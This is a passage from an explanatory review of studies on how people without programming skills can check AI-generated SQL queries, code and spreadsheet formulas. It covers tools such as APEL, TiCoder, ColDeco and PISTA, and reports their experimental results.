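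MISP's questions could greatly help people who would not have suspected an error, because a question shows them where to look. But MISP had the lowest accuracy in all three experiments that included it, and 16 of the 26 participants in the experiment by Ning and colleagues ranked it the least useful method. Half of the participants in the STEPS experiment complained that the questions were inefficient. They completed only three tasks in ten minutes.

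Users' wrong answers can explain only part of this. Tian and colleagues also tested MISP with a simulated user who always gave the right answer, and accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 64.4%, so more than a third of the queries were still wrong. Answering yes or no about a column often cannot fix a query that lacks a condition or has the wrong structure.

The parser's uncertainty is also an unreliable guide to what it should ask the user. In the experiment by Rai and colleagues, the parser was sometimes more than 95% confident in a wrong query. A system that asks only when the parser is uncertain would accept such a query without checking with the user. With the faulty cat-and-dog query, it might instead ask whether to use the students' first names, and the user would correctly say yes.

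A user can answer the software truthfully and still confirm a mistake. For the question about which recording company was founded earliest, the software might ask whether the query should use the column for the founding year. Most people would say yes, not knowing that the column gives the year the orchestra was founded. Someone who knew the tables well enough to notice this would need less help from a dialogue.

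The experiments with real users scored the final queries, so they do not show how often people answered individual questions correctly. To find out, researchers would have to record what each participant wanted and compare it with every answer. MISP also predates current language models, which can phrase questions much better and understand a reply in free text. Better phrasing would help with the orchestras if the question mentioned whose founding year it was, but it would not help if the software failed to detect that it needed to ask.

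Non-experts can answer questions about the data more easily than questions about the query. For example, someone who asks about Kyle can choose between two students named Kyle once they see both, without knowing which column the parser used or why.

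## Choosing the right answer on a small example

A person who can't read SQL can still look at a short list of students and their pets and work out who owns both a cat and a dog. Zhong and colleagues built APEL (Active Programming by Examples) around this ability. The system shows the person the question, a tiny made-up database and several possible answers, and the person picks the right answer. It never shows them a query, either in SQL or in English. The answers come from different candidate queries, so choosing an answer also chooses between the queries.

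This only works if the database is a distinguishing example, meaning a small input on which the candidate queries give different answers. Here is one for the cat-and-dog question:

| Student ID | First name | Last name | Pet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice | Jones | cat |
| 2 | Alice | Smith | dog |
| 3 | Omar | Reed | cat |
| 3 | Omar | Reed | dog |

The two Alices come from the paper, and without Omar the right answer would be an empty list. The faulty query compares first names and returns "Alice, Omar", while the correct query returns only "Omar". Most people would pick "Omar", since neither Alice owns both animals. To notice the error from an English description of the faulty query, someone would have to imagine two students with the same first name, whereas this database already includes them.

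### From one question to sixteen candidates

APEL handles each question in five steps:

1. Codex, an early OpenAI language model for code, writes 4,000 queries for the question. A program throws out the ones that don't run.
2. The program groups queries that return the same answers on 1,000 random databases and keeps the 16 largest groups. The more queries a group contains, the higher its starting probability.
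3. The program searches for a small database on which the likely candidates disagree.
4. The person sees up to six different answers and picks one, or picks "none of the above".
5. The program raises the probability of the candidates that return the chosen answer and lowers the others. It then goes back to step 3, unless one candidate has passed 90% or the person has already made three choices.

At the end, APEL outputs the most probable query. It can only output a query that the parser has proposed, so it needs a fairly good parser to begin with.

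### How an answer changes the probabilities

People make mistakes, so APEL doesn't discard a candidate just because somebody picked a different answer. It uses Bayes' rule to make the candidate less likely:

new *p*(*s*) ∝ old *p*(*s*) × P(*r* | *s*(*i*))

Here *s* is a candidate query, *i* is the example database, and *s*(*i*) is the answer the query returns on that database. The person's choice is *r*, and P(*r* | *s*(*i*)) is the chance of that choice if *s*(*i*) were the right answer. The sign ∝ means the program rescales the results to add up to 1.

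Zhong and colleagues began by assuming that people know the right answer 70% of the time and otherwise choose at random. With three options, the chance of picking the right answer is then 0.7 + 0.3/3 = 0.8, and the chance of picking each wrong one is 0.1.

Suppose the parser gives the faulty cat-and-dog query a probability of 0.6 and the correct one 0.4. The person sees the options "Alice, Omar", "Omar" and "none of the above", and picks "Omar".

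| | Faulty query | Correct query |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Chance of picking "Omar" if this query is right | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.06 | 0.32 |
| Probability after (product divided by 0.38) | 0.16 | 0.84 |

One right answer raises the probability of the correct query from 0.40 to about 0.84. A second, on another database or from another person, would raise it to about 0.98. Later right answers can also undo a mistake. If the person had picked "Alice, Omar", the probability would have dropped to about 0.08, but one right answer would then bring it back to 0.40 and another to about 0.84.

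The 0.98 figure assumes the two answers are independent. Someone who misreads a question will probably misread it again on the next database, and several people may misread the same unclear wording. The formula counts each repeated mistake as new evidence, so the program can assign a wrong query a probability close to 1.

### Finding a database worth showing

Most small databases would be useless for the cat-and-dog question. If every student has a different first name, both queries return the same list, and the person's choice reveals nothing about which query is right. APEL therefore estimates in advance how much it can expect to learn from each database. It measures its uncertainty about the candidates as entropy:

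H = −Σ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*)

Entropy is 0 bits if one candidate is certain and 1 bit if two candidates are equally likely. The expected information gain of a database is the entropy before the person answers minus the average entropy afterwards, with each answer weighted by its probability.

With probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the entropy is 0.97 bits. The database with the two Alices has an expected gain of about 0.43 bits if the person answers as assumed, and 0.97 bits if they never make a mistake. A database without shared first names has a gain of zero.

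No simple formula produces the best database, so APEL uses a search method that Zhong and colleagues call "fuzz-then-drop". Fuzzing is a software testing technique that tries large numbers of random inputs. The program generates many large random databases and keeps the one with the highest expected gain. It then repeatedly removes a random 5% of the rows. If the gain falls, it tries up to 20 different removals and keeps the best. It runs the whole search three times and chooses the most informative database with no more than 30 rows, breaking ties in favor of smaller ones.

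To test the method without human error, Zhong and colleagues simulated a person who always picks the right answer. On 524 questions from Spider, accuracy measured against Spider's own queries rose from 72% to 91%. The simulated person saw an average of ten rows per question across all rounds. When the program used Spider's original sample databases instead, accuracy reached 86%, although those databases had 33,295 rows on average. A few well-chosen rows can therefore be more useful for identifying the right query than a large amount of ordinary data.

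However, finding one database could take several minutes, so Zhong and colleagues computed all the databases for their human study in advance.

Random databases can also be confusing. They may put the United States in Asia, or contain only one person when the user has to find the oldest. APEL takes its values from real sample data and tries to avoid such oddities. Unfortunately, it also treats two people having the same name as an oddity. If all names in the sample data are different, it keeps them different unless it can't find an informative database that way.

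If the two cat-and-dog queries were the only candidates, the program would drop the restriction that names be unique and produce the database with two Alices. But if a third candidate differed from both in some other way, a database with unique names could still distinguish it from them, and the person would see that database first. With at most three choices per question, the person might never see the two Alices.

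### Eleven students without SQL

For the human study, Zhong and colleagues recruited 11 university students who had never used SQL and were not studying computer science. After a 12-minute video, the students worked through sets of 30 questions from Spider, 240 in all. About 2.5 students answered each question, and each made 1.84 choices on average. The databases had about eight rows.

The students picked the right option 72% of the time. APEL combined their choices, using estimates of how reliable each student was and how difficult each database was. It made these estimates without the answer key, mainly from how often people agreed with each other and with Codex.

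| Share of queries that were correct | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extra hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex alone | 78% | 65% | 43% | 36% | 59% |
| One randomly chosen student | 75% | 71% | 65% | 49% | 67% |
| All students combined | 83% | 80% | 73% | 47% | 75% |
| Spider's original annotators | 93% | 78% | 63% | 50% | 75% |
| Questions with a correct candidate | 91% | 91% | 92% | 69% | 88% |

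Together, students who couldn't read the queries picked as many correct ones as the experts had written. Their improvement over Codex was statistically significant (p < 0.001).

Choosing the answers took a lot of work, though. Each set of 30 questions took one to two hours, or two to four minutes per question, compared with 24 seconds for the students in the experiment by Rai and colleagues. Some of Zhong's participants found the task so boring that they wouldn't want to do it again. Others struggled with arithmetic, such as adding 170,115 and 50,456, because even a small database can contain awkward numbers.

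The students also received help that ordinary users don't get. The video taught them that two people can have the same name, which is the fact that exposes the faulty cat-and-dog query. It also warned them not to overlook words like "no". They could earn up to $10 on top of the $15 for each set if their answers matched the answer key. When they moved the mouse over a value, the interface highlighted its other occurrences, which made it easier to follow an ID from one table to another.

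### What Spider's experts got wrong

Zhong and colleagues needed better reference queries than Spider's to score the students, so two of them answered all 240 questions with APEL and discussed every disagreement. They then compared their results with Spider's queries and corrected 61 of them, writing down a reason for each correction. They kept the original query if the question was ambiguous. Spider's corresponding author endorsed the changes.

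Most of the mistakes they describe are easy to expose with the right row:

| What the expert's query does | What exposes it |
|---|---|
| Matches first names instead of students | Two students with the same first name, one with a cat and one with a dog |
| Leaves out singers without concerts | A singer who has never given a concert |
| Returns one youngest person | Two people who are equally young |
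| Counts only countries listed as exactly "Republic" | A country listed as "Federal Republic" |
| Treats a missing value as the highest one | An empty cell |

No extra row helps with the question about the earliest recording company, because the table only records when the orchestras were founded. The right response is that the database can't answer the question, but APEL doesn't offer this option. One participant noticed the problem and reported it in a comment box.

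Some of these mistakes were partly deliberate. According to Zhong and colleagues, Spider's creators preferred short, plausible queries because parsers at the time were too weak to learn longer ones. Such shortcuts do little harm while researchers are only comparing parsers with each other, but they matter once people rely on the answers.

"Expert" may also be too strong a word. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Automated Validating and Fixing of Text-to-SQL Translation with Execution Consistency* that 11 undergraduates wrote most of Spider. Its creators spent more than 450 hours reviewing it, but Yang and colleagues still found errors in 810 of the 2,147 queries in its test set (37.7%). In a sample from its training data, the error rate ranged from 13% for easy queries to 64% for extra hard ones. They also found errors in half of BIRD's development set. A later audit, *Pervasive Annotation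 Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), reports widespread errors in parts of BIRD and Spider 2.0.

Yang and colleagues also used distinguishing examples, but had a language model, rather than a person, choose the answer on each one. They replaced the random search with a program that uses logic to look for a database on which two queries give different results. Using a language model saves human effort, but the model can misread the question, and may well misread it in the same way as the parser. Yang and colleagues therefore also had four students who knew SQL review every test query by hand.

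### How much the 75% proves

The researchers made the answer key using APEL, the tool they were testing. If two candidates differ only on databases that APEL never produced, the researchers could have chosen the wrong one and marked the students right for doing the same. They were careful, and the endorsement from Spider's side supports their key, but it probably still favours APEL somewhat. The experts' score of 75% is the share of Spider's queries that Zhong and colleagues left unchanged (179 of 240), so any faults they missed also raise that score.

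The result for one student is more relevant to someone checking their own query than the combined result, since users rarely have two colleagues answer the same question. One student raised accuracy from 59% to 67%, half the gain of the whole group. On easy questions, one student did slightly worse than Codex alone (75% against 78%). The single-student figures are a little low because, for this calculation, Zhong and colleagues eliminated every candidate that conflicted with the student's answers instead of making it less likely, so a single mistake could remove the correct query.

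For 12% of the questions, none of the 16 candidates was correct. The students could choose "none of the above", but if all the candidates' answers are on the screen, rejecting them all counts equally against every candidate and leaves their probabilities unchanged. APEL then outputs a query that everyone has rejected, because it was designed to label training data and always produces a query. A tool for checking queries would have to stop and warn the user. The study also reports no catch rate or false alarm rate, because the students never judged a finished query.

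Better parsers would improve the list of candidates, but people still couldn't correct some mistakes by choosing among them. If every candidate for the chemical-sites question uses the outdated location column, no example can lead to the right query. The made-up data also keep people from using what they know about the real data. In the training video, participants saw a table that puts Brazil in Europe and were told to accept it. A safety officer who knows that there should be about 200 sites can't use that to check a query on eight invented rows.

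The students' combined answers produced a correct query for only 47% of the extra hard questions, although a correct candidate existed for 69%. Even with a small database, people have to work out the answer to a complicated question in their heads. The wording can also be unclear. One question asked for properties that are "either houses or apartments with more than 1 room", which leaves open whether the houses need more than one room. APEL can show a house with a single room, but the students had to guess whether the question's author meant to include it, while someone asking their own question could decide.

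Zhong and colleagues see their method, APEL, as relevant to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work people can't fully check. APEL lets people supervise a program they don't understand by answering questions they do understand. In their study, this depended on having a correct program among the candidates, a small case that distinguished it from the others, and people who knew the right answer for that case.

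### Approving tests for code

Programmers already check code with small examples called tests, each of which pairs an input with the result a function should return. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Naik and colleagues, 2022) introduced TiCoder, which uses a language model to write both the code and the tests and asks the user whether each test is right.

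*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a user who makes the request "Find the shared elements from two lists". TiCoder might first show a test in which the lists [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] give [2, 3], and the user approves it. In the next test, [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] give [2, 2]. The user rejects this test because they want each element only once, and TiCoder removes every program that keeps the duplicate.

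Most programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues accepted a postcondition with a similar fault. They would probably have noticed the fault if they had seen an example with a repeated number.

TiCoder prefers tests that divide the candidate programs evenly, because such a test removes about half of them whichever way the user answers. It runs each test on every program, counts how many pass and how many fail, and scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. With five programs, a split of two and three scores 0.67, while a split of one and four scores 0.25.

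The score can rank a useless test first. In one case, that test used the share of zeros in an empty list. Eight programs passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed, which gives a score of 0.73. An empty list has no share of zeros, so the only sensible reply was "undefined", which gave TiCoder no information.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested TiCoder on 15 people who knew Python. Lahiri later called them professional developers, but nine came from universities. Each participant did three tasks, using a different version of the assistant for each. Each task had one correct program from a public set of programming exercises and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5. Participants had to find the correct program or say that none was right. One version showed all five programs. Another had participants approve or reject two tests first, then showed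 only the programs that fitted their answers. In the remaining version, participants filled in the result of each test themselves.

| | Programs only | Approve or reject tests | Fill in the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 s | 284 s | 254 s |
| Mental load, from 0 to 100 | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests roughly doubled the success rate (p = 0.001). The other differences in accuracy and the differences in time were not significant. Part of the gain comes from having fewer programs to read, since participants who answered correctly had only three or four left. The researchers also picked tests that each caught one or two of the wrong programs, so participants never saw a useless test. Participants still had to read the remaining code, so the results don't show how people without programming skills would do.

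One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the right answer is 0. Everyone who saw a test with this answer approved it. Half of those who had to fill in the answer themselves wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have approved a test that wrongly showed 3. APEL reduces this risk by showing several answers side by side, so a person inclined to say 3 can at least see that 0 is possible.

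Mistakes are also more harmful in TiCoder than in APEL. TiCoder removes every program that conflicts with the user's answer, so one wrong answer can remove all the correct programs, and later answers can't restore them. Fakhoury and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a test they are unsure about.

Their larger experiments avoid this problem by using a correct program in place of the user. On one set of short Python tasks, approving or rejecting a single test raised GPT-4's accuracy from 67% to 82%, and five tests raised it to 84%. When the user supplies the results, the paper reports an average gain of about 46 percentage points after five rounds, but the individual gains it lists average only about 34. These figures are upper limits, since real users make mistakes.

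### Later systems

Tests only show how a program behaves on the inputs they contain. In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) consider this a serious weakness, because the program can still fail on a rare case that nobody tests. Their system, VLP, translates the code back into structured English, mostly by fixed rules. A language model then compares the English with the user's request, highlights the lines that may not match, and asks a question about each of them.

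Yuan and colleagues compared VLP with TiCoder and two other tools with eight participants, half of whom had little programming experience. VLP offered the best balance between the time people spent and the share of programs that ended up correct. But each tool got only 16 attempts, two for each of eight tasks, so this is weak evidence about non-programmers. The researchers had also selected tasks that the first version of the code failed, so the study measured how well people helped repair faulty programs, not how often they would object to correct ones.

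In one analysis of about 400 bugs in code by two recent models, almost half of the bugs visible in the English description arose because the request had left something unspecified. For example, a program might drop records that the user wanted to keep. Examples are a good way to settle what a request leaves unspecified. As Lahiri points out, "remove duplicates" could turn the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4 or into 1, 3, 4. Many people wouldn't notice that their request was ambiguous until they saw both results, and then they could choose immediately.

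Newer database tools also choose their questions carefully, but they don't necessarily show example data. *ARCS* (2026) offers multiple-choice options instead of asking for free-text feedback, since free text takes more effort and can add new ambiguities. *PleaSQLarify* (2026) cites research in which non-experts strongly preferred choosing from options to writing a detailed request. Neither the format of *ARCS* nor the non-experts' preference shows that people choose correctly.

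Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation*, choose questions by the same measure as APEL but ask them in words. In their example, someone wants a list of employees in sales who joined after 2020, and the four candidate queries have probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, which gives an entropy of 1.92 bits. One of the candidates with a probability of 0.2 also includes the marketing department. Asking whether marketing belongs in the list would reduce the entropy by 0.72 bits on average. The system calculates this average reduction for every open point and asks about the point where it is largest.

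This determines which point the system raises, but users still have to understand the question. For the date, Qiu and colleagues suggest asking whether "after 2020" means "> 2020 or ≥ 2020". Many people who don't know SQL would have to think about the symbols, and some would guess. APEL would show them an employee who joined in June 2020 and ask whether she belongs on the list.

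## Spreadsheet formulas and data analyses written by AI

APEL has to generate a small table before anyone can check a query on it, but a spreadsheet already contains a table. People usually copy a formula down a whole column, so every row shows a result next to the data it came from. Someone who doesn't understand the formula can still check a few rows by working out what the results should be.

A spreadsheet's grid shows only the results of formulas, so the user has to click on a cell to see its formula. The rows also come from ordinary data, which may not include a case where the formula goes wrong.

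People made mistakes in spreadsheets long before AI wrote any formulas, and researchers have measured how many of these mistakes other people find.

### Searching a spreadsheet for planted errors

In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) gave 60 undergraduates in information systems a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they caught 63% of the errors. They then inspected the spreadsheet again in groups of three and caught 83%. The groups found no new errors but only pooled what their members had already found alone, and one group missed an error that one of its members had found. Pooling helped most with the errors that were hardest to find. The students had also been overconfident when they worked alone.

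The students in *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) took roughly 45 minutes to inspect the spreadsheet, which had only about 20 different formulas. They spent more than two minutes per formula and still did worse on the longer ones.

Panko's students caught 63% of the errors, which is better than the 49% for programmers judging assertions. But the students were looking for errors in a spreadsheet, and a catch rate means little without a false alarm rate.

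Bishop and McDaid (2008) used a stricter test in *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, counting only the errors that people corrected. Their participants were 13 professionals, most of them accountants, and 34 second-year students of accounting and finance. The workbook covered a company's payroll, office expenses and five-year projections, and contained 42 planted errors. An instruction page listed some of the company's rules, for example that only employees with code B or C could receive overtime pay.

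| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula (such as a wrong range of cells) | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Data entry (such as a number stored as text) | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Violation of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Clerical (such as a spelling mistake) | 4 | 17% | 11% |
| All | 42 | 72% | 58% |

The professionals did better on formulas and finished sooner, in 28 minutes on average compared with 36. Kaufman and colleagues found no such advantage for experienced programmers, and Bishop and McDaid mention a 1993 experiment in which spreadsheet experts were no better than novices at finding formula errors. The 1993 result may differ because participants rated their own expertise. Chance may also explain the difference, since there were only 13 professionals.

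Most of the professionals thought the spelling mistakes didn't matter, so they hardly looked for them. In an earlier version of the exercise, 228 students who knew there might be clerical errors found 66% of them. The two workbooks were not identical, but a gap this large suggests that the errors people find depend a great deal on which errors they are looking for.

### Two formulas that most professionals got wrong

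One of the planted errors was in this formula, which compares the company's expenses with a limit:

```
=IF(F10+F18>7000,"Exceeds Limit","Within Limit")
```

The limit should have been 70,000, according to a note on the spreadsheet. Nearly all the professionals looked at the cell twice, for about 12 to 14 seconds each time, but only 38% corrected it, compared with 58% of the students. Bishop and McDaid suggest that the professionals understood the logic at once, so they didn't study the number. If so, fluency can make people skim over details, much as the SQL users who searched for authors named Adam overlooked the percent signs.

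The other formula took a figure from a different sheet:

| Formula in the workbook | Correct formula |
|---|---|
| `='Office Expenses'!F10*4` | `='Office Expenses'!F18` |

The formula contains two mistakes. It refers to the wrong cell, and it multiplies by four to convert a quarterly figure to a yearly one, although the correct cell already holds a yearly figure. Again, 38% of the professionals corrected the formula. Another 46% noticed a problem but didn't repair the formula correctly, and most of these fixed the cell reference but left the multiplication in place. So fewer than half of those who noticed a problem ended up with a correct formula. People may stop looking for mistakes once they have found one. Only 12% of the students corrected this formula.

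Bishop and McDaid also recorded every cell that participants selected or changed. People who inspected more cells corrected more errors, and the share of cells they inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in the number of corrections. A person can hardly correct a formula without opening it, but making people click on more cells may not help as much as this correlation suggests. Careful people probably inspect more cells and also think harder about each one. The measure also counts any edited cell as inspected, so correcting an error automatically raises it.

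### When AI writes the formulas

Formula mistakes can have serious consequences. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure* (Thorne and Collins, 2026) classified 121 publicly reported spreadsheet failures from 1995 to 2026 and attributed 71 of them to faulty formulas, wrong entries or mishandled data. In one well-known case, two Harvard economists calculated averages with a formula that left out five countries, and governments cited the resulting paper, which also had other disputed features, to justify austerity. Because the collection contains only failures that became public, it can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen.

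Thorne and Collins expect AI to prevent some small slips, such as syntax typos, but also to repeat its own mistakes. If a generated formula is wrong, it may be wrong everywhere someone reuses it. They base this on earlier research and reasoning, because nearly all of their own cases involve human error.

*MBABench-2.0* (2026) tested AI agents, which build or change whole workbooks by themselves, on 101 finance tasks. The best agent passed only 16%. Most of the numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement, not from broken formulas. In one workbook, a payroll that runs every two weeks paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month. Another workbook compared a gross profit that included other operating income with a budgeted gross profit that did not.

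These errors are the spreadsheet equivalent of a query that looks plausible but is wrong. Anyone who knows the wage bill would notice if it doubled. The error in gross profit is more dangerous because the wrong figure could easily be close to the right one, and both are called gross profit.

The workbooks also contained deeply nested formulas, with functions inside functions, which are hard to audit. According to *MBABench* (2026), an earlier version of the benchmark, several agents often calculated the numbers elsewhere and typed in the results instead of writing formulas. The numbers were usually right, but the user has no formula to inspect, and the results don't change when somebody corrects an input.

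People cannot easily solve this problem by having software inspect the spreadsheet for them. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010) tested two inspection programs on 44 spreadsheets, and they did far worse than human inspectors. Current agents are far more capable, but *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports that their performance still drops markedly when they repair formulas whose errors are visible to anyone as codes such as #REF!.

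### Splitting a formula into columns

ColDeco, a tool by Ferdowsi and colleagues, lets people inspect a generated column without reading its code. *Co-audit* (2023), a paper on tools for double-checking AI output, describes how it works. The user can split the column into helper columns, each with an intermediate result and a description in English. ColDeco also summarises how the program treats the rows, so that users can quickly find the ones that need a closer look.

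The example in *Co-audit* is a program that abbreviates people's names to their initials. Here is an invented case of the same kind. The program takes the first letter of the first word, the first letter of the second word and the first letter of the last word:

| Full name | Initials of first and second words | Initial of last word | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Mary Cole | AM | C | AMC |
| Omar Reed | OR | R | ORR |
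| Ana Maria Lopez Cruz | AM | C | AMC |

The program works for Ada, but it counts Omar's surname twice because he has no middle name. A user who saw only "ORR" might not know what went wrong. The helper column shows that the program used the R from his surname as a middle initial.

In a table of 2,000 people, the user might never scroll down to Omar's row. If the software groups the rows by how the program handles them, all the two-word names are together and the user needs to check only one of them. Four-word names form another group. Ana's initials could be AMC or AMLC, depending on the user's taste, and the user may not have considered the choice before seeing her row.

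This partly serves the purpose of a distinguishing example, using data the user already knows, but APEL can create a case that the table lacks. If everyone in the table has exactly one middle name, ColDeco has nothing unusual to show, and the formula will fail only when someone adds Omar.

Helper columns also show only what the formula calculates. Suppose a formula for overtime pay multiplies hours by the hourly rate but ignores the rule that only employees with code B or C can receive overtime. The columns for the hours and the rate would both be correct, and the only sign of the mistake would be the lack of a column for the code.

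How much helper columns raise the catch rate is hard to say, though intermediate results hardly changed accuracy in the small test of SQLucid.

### Restating the request in a fixed style

*What It Wants Me To Say* (Liu, Sarkar and colleagues, 2023) presents a different approach, called grounded abstraction matching. The user types a request, and a language model writes Python code, which the user never sees. The software runs the code, adds the result to the spreadsheet, and translates the code into short English steps in a consistent style. The user can edit these steps and submit them as a new request.

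The translation works by rules, as in some tools that describe SQL. The software first converts the code into a simpler representation that leaves out details of Python, then fills in a phrase for each operation. It also tracks whether a value is text or a list, so it can write "first letter" or "first word" instead of the literal "first element".

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a table of astronauts. One column gives each astronaut's total hours in space, and another lists their missions, separated by commas. The user types "calculate average mission length". The software adds a column and displays two steps. Step 1 creates a column for the mission length, and step 2 divides the hours in space by "count 'STS'", a number taken from the list of missions.

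The code counts missions by how often "STS" appears. This works for Space Shuttle missions, which have names such as STS-119, but not for others, such as Apollo 11. Astronauts who never flew on the shuttle get a count of zero, and their cells stay empty. In the example, the user notices the empty cells, reads step 2 and sees why. She changes the step to count the commas and add one, which gives the right results.

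Her suspicion depended on the empty cells. The table also includes Joseph Acaba, who spent 3,307 hours in space on one shuttle mission and one Soyuz mission. His average is 1,653.5 hours, but the faulty code divides by one and returns 3,307, which looks reasonable. If every astronaut in the table had flown on the shuttle at least once, no cell would have been empty, and she would have had to find the error by reading step 2 with no particular reason to doubt it. She would have had a fair chance, because "count 'STS'" is an odd phrase that is not in her request.

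The steps are mainly meant to teach people how to phrase requests that the software can handle. Liu and colleagues say they are not trying to explain the code. Wording that works well as an instruction to the model can be a poor explanation for users. For example, most users don't know that programmers call a piece of text a "string", so the software writes "text". Python counts from zero, so a request for "the item in position 1" produced the second item. The software therefore adds one to such numbers before displaying them and subtracts one before sending them back.

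To find out whether the English steps worked as instructions, Liu and colleagues submitted them unchanged and compared the new results with the old ones. The results matched in about 85% of cases, both for 126 test requests and for 191 requests from people in their user study. The steps could therefore describe the first program correctly and still produce a different one when someone used them as a request. The model was Codex, from 2021, and a current one would probably be more consistent.

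Half of the user study's 24 participants used this tool. The other half used a version that instead gave general advice, such as breaking the task into steps and specifying the kind of result they expected. Participants had up to 15 minutes for each of three tasks, one of which resembled the astronaut example. Liu and colleagues conclude that people who saw the restated steps recovered better from failures, understood better what the tool could do, and felt more confident and in control.

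That is encouraging for users who know that a result is wrong and want to fix it, but it is weaker evidence that users would notice a wrong result. Fourteen of the participants also wrote code regularly, and only three had little or no programming experience.

### Assistants that plan, pause and ask

Newer assistants can build an entire workbook. *TableTalk* (Liang, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) presents one that works in small steps and suggests three possible next steps each time. Twenty people who program spreadsheets tested it against a simpler agent, and other spreadsheet users were 2.3 times more likely to prefer the workbooks made with TableTalk. The 20 participants also spent about 112 seconds less thinking about how to carry out individual actions, which was 12.6% of the total time. But the preference doesn't show that the workbooks were correct, since someone comparing two budgets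 is likely to notice the layout and missing categories before a faulty sum.

Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, tested a planning feature that Microsoft has since added to Excel. The assistant asks questions about the task, then presents a plan of at most seven one-sentence steps before it changes anything. The user can edit or reorder the steps, or run only the first few. Twenty-four people who knew how to use formulas completed one task with the plan and one without it. Each task was to make a budget or a schedule, or to use a table of data to choose a holiday or a film.

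| What participants did with the planning feature | Number out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spoke positively about being able to edit or rearrange the plan | 14 |
| Made any change to the first plan | 10 |
| Carried out only part of the plan first | 6 |
| Edited the plan directly | 2 |

The finished workbooks were much the same with and without the plan, although most participants preferred having it. Kumar and colleagues see value in controls that make people feel in charge even when they don't use them. Such controls may improve people's experience of the tool, but they can correct a misunderstanding only when people use them.

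The assistant's questions had a clearer effect. Participants answered 88 of the 99 questions. With the plan, 14% of their requirements came up after the assistant had changed the workbook, compared with 41% without it. This is useful for people who haven't decided what they want. But, as Kumar and colleagues point out, the assistant also determines which questions come up. If it doesn't ask about something, the user may not think of it either.

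The study does not show whether planning helps people catch wrong formulas. The tasks had no single right answer, and the plan left out technical details by design. A step such as "Add a summary of monthly spending" fits both a correct formula and one that omits December.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) describes PISTA, an assistant that pauses after each important step, explains what it did, and shows the formula with the cells it reads and writes. Users can ask about a step or correct it. A correction creates a new branch and keeps the old version, so users can compare the two.

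Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, did one task with PISTA and one with an assistant that made all its changes at once. Each task had five requirements, such as calculating revenue with probabilities from another sheet.

| | PISTA | All at once |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Problems detected per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Points in participants' explanations of what the assistant did | 4.38 | 2.94 |

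Participants understood the work significantly better with PISTA (p = 0.015) and felt more in control. But the workbooks were hardly any better, and nearly half of the requirements remained unmet. The paper claims that people detected errors they would have missed in a finished workbook. Some participants reported this, but the average difference in problems detected was about one every three sessions, including problems the tool pointed out. Calculating the share of problems people caught would require knowing how many each session contained.

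Seeing each step may also make people less careful. One participant trusted PISTA more because of its explanations and "didn't feel the need to be as thorough". Sabouri and colleagues treat the added trust as a benefit, although the workbooks did not improve by a similar amount.

### Marketing professionals and eight analyses

The people in these experiments could read formulas, or at least had used them. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested ten people who knew the subject but had no professional experience of programming or data science. All ten worked in marketing, sales or business development, had a university degree, and used marketing data at work at least once a month.

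The participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an imaginary television company. Llama 3.1, an open language model, had written and run the code for each analysis and then described its methods and results in English. Virk and Liu checked the descriptions and corrected any that were inaccurate or incomplete. The participants never saw the code.

Virk and Liu took several steps to make participants look carefully. Each task came with a highlighted note that the AI often makes mistakes and that some might be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. They received $8, and the three who did best got another $6.

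Every analysis had at least one flaw. Here are some of them:

| What the task asked for | What was wrong with the analysis |
|---|---|
| The increase in sales at the best price between $800 and $1,200 | It tested only $1,000 |
| What drives growth over several weeks, as opposed to the current week | It related sales only to the same week's factors |
| The best settings for everything that drives sales | It also "optimised" a competitor's online advertising |
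| The model that best predicts sales | It reported the error in a form that is hard to interpret |
| The effect of more promotions or discounts | It assumed that they never lose their effect |
| The reasons for sudden peaks in sales | It ignored holidays |

Virk and Liu call a flaw safety-critical if missing it could lead to a poor decision, and they classify all but the last flaw in the table this way. Participants found no flaw consistently. Many of the flaws that came up were noticed by only one person, and everyone missed some of the safety-critical ones.

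Lack of technical knowledge can't fully explain why participants missed flaws. About 72% of the flaws they found had some technical content, so they were able to criticise technical work. About 41% required neither technical nor marketing knowledge. Most participants also missed the absence of holidays, even though any marketing professional knows about holidays.

Some participants discussed the general approach without examining the details. One called comparing two models a "productive idea". Others wanted to see charts or concrete figures. The analysis used to choose a model gave a mean squared error of about 134 million, which is the average of the squared differences between predicted and actual sales. That number is hard to interpret, but its square root, about 11,600, is a rough guide to how far off a typical prediction was, and a manager could compare it with normal weekly sales.

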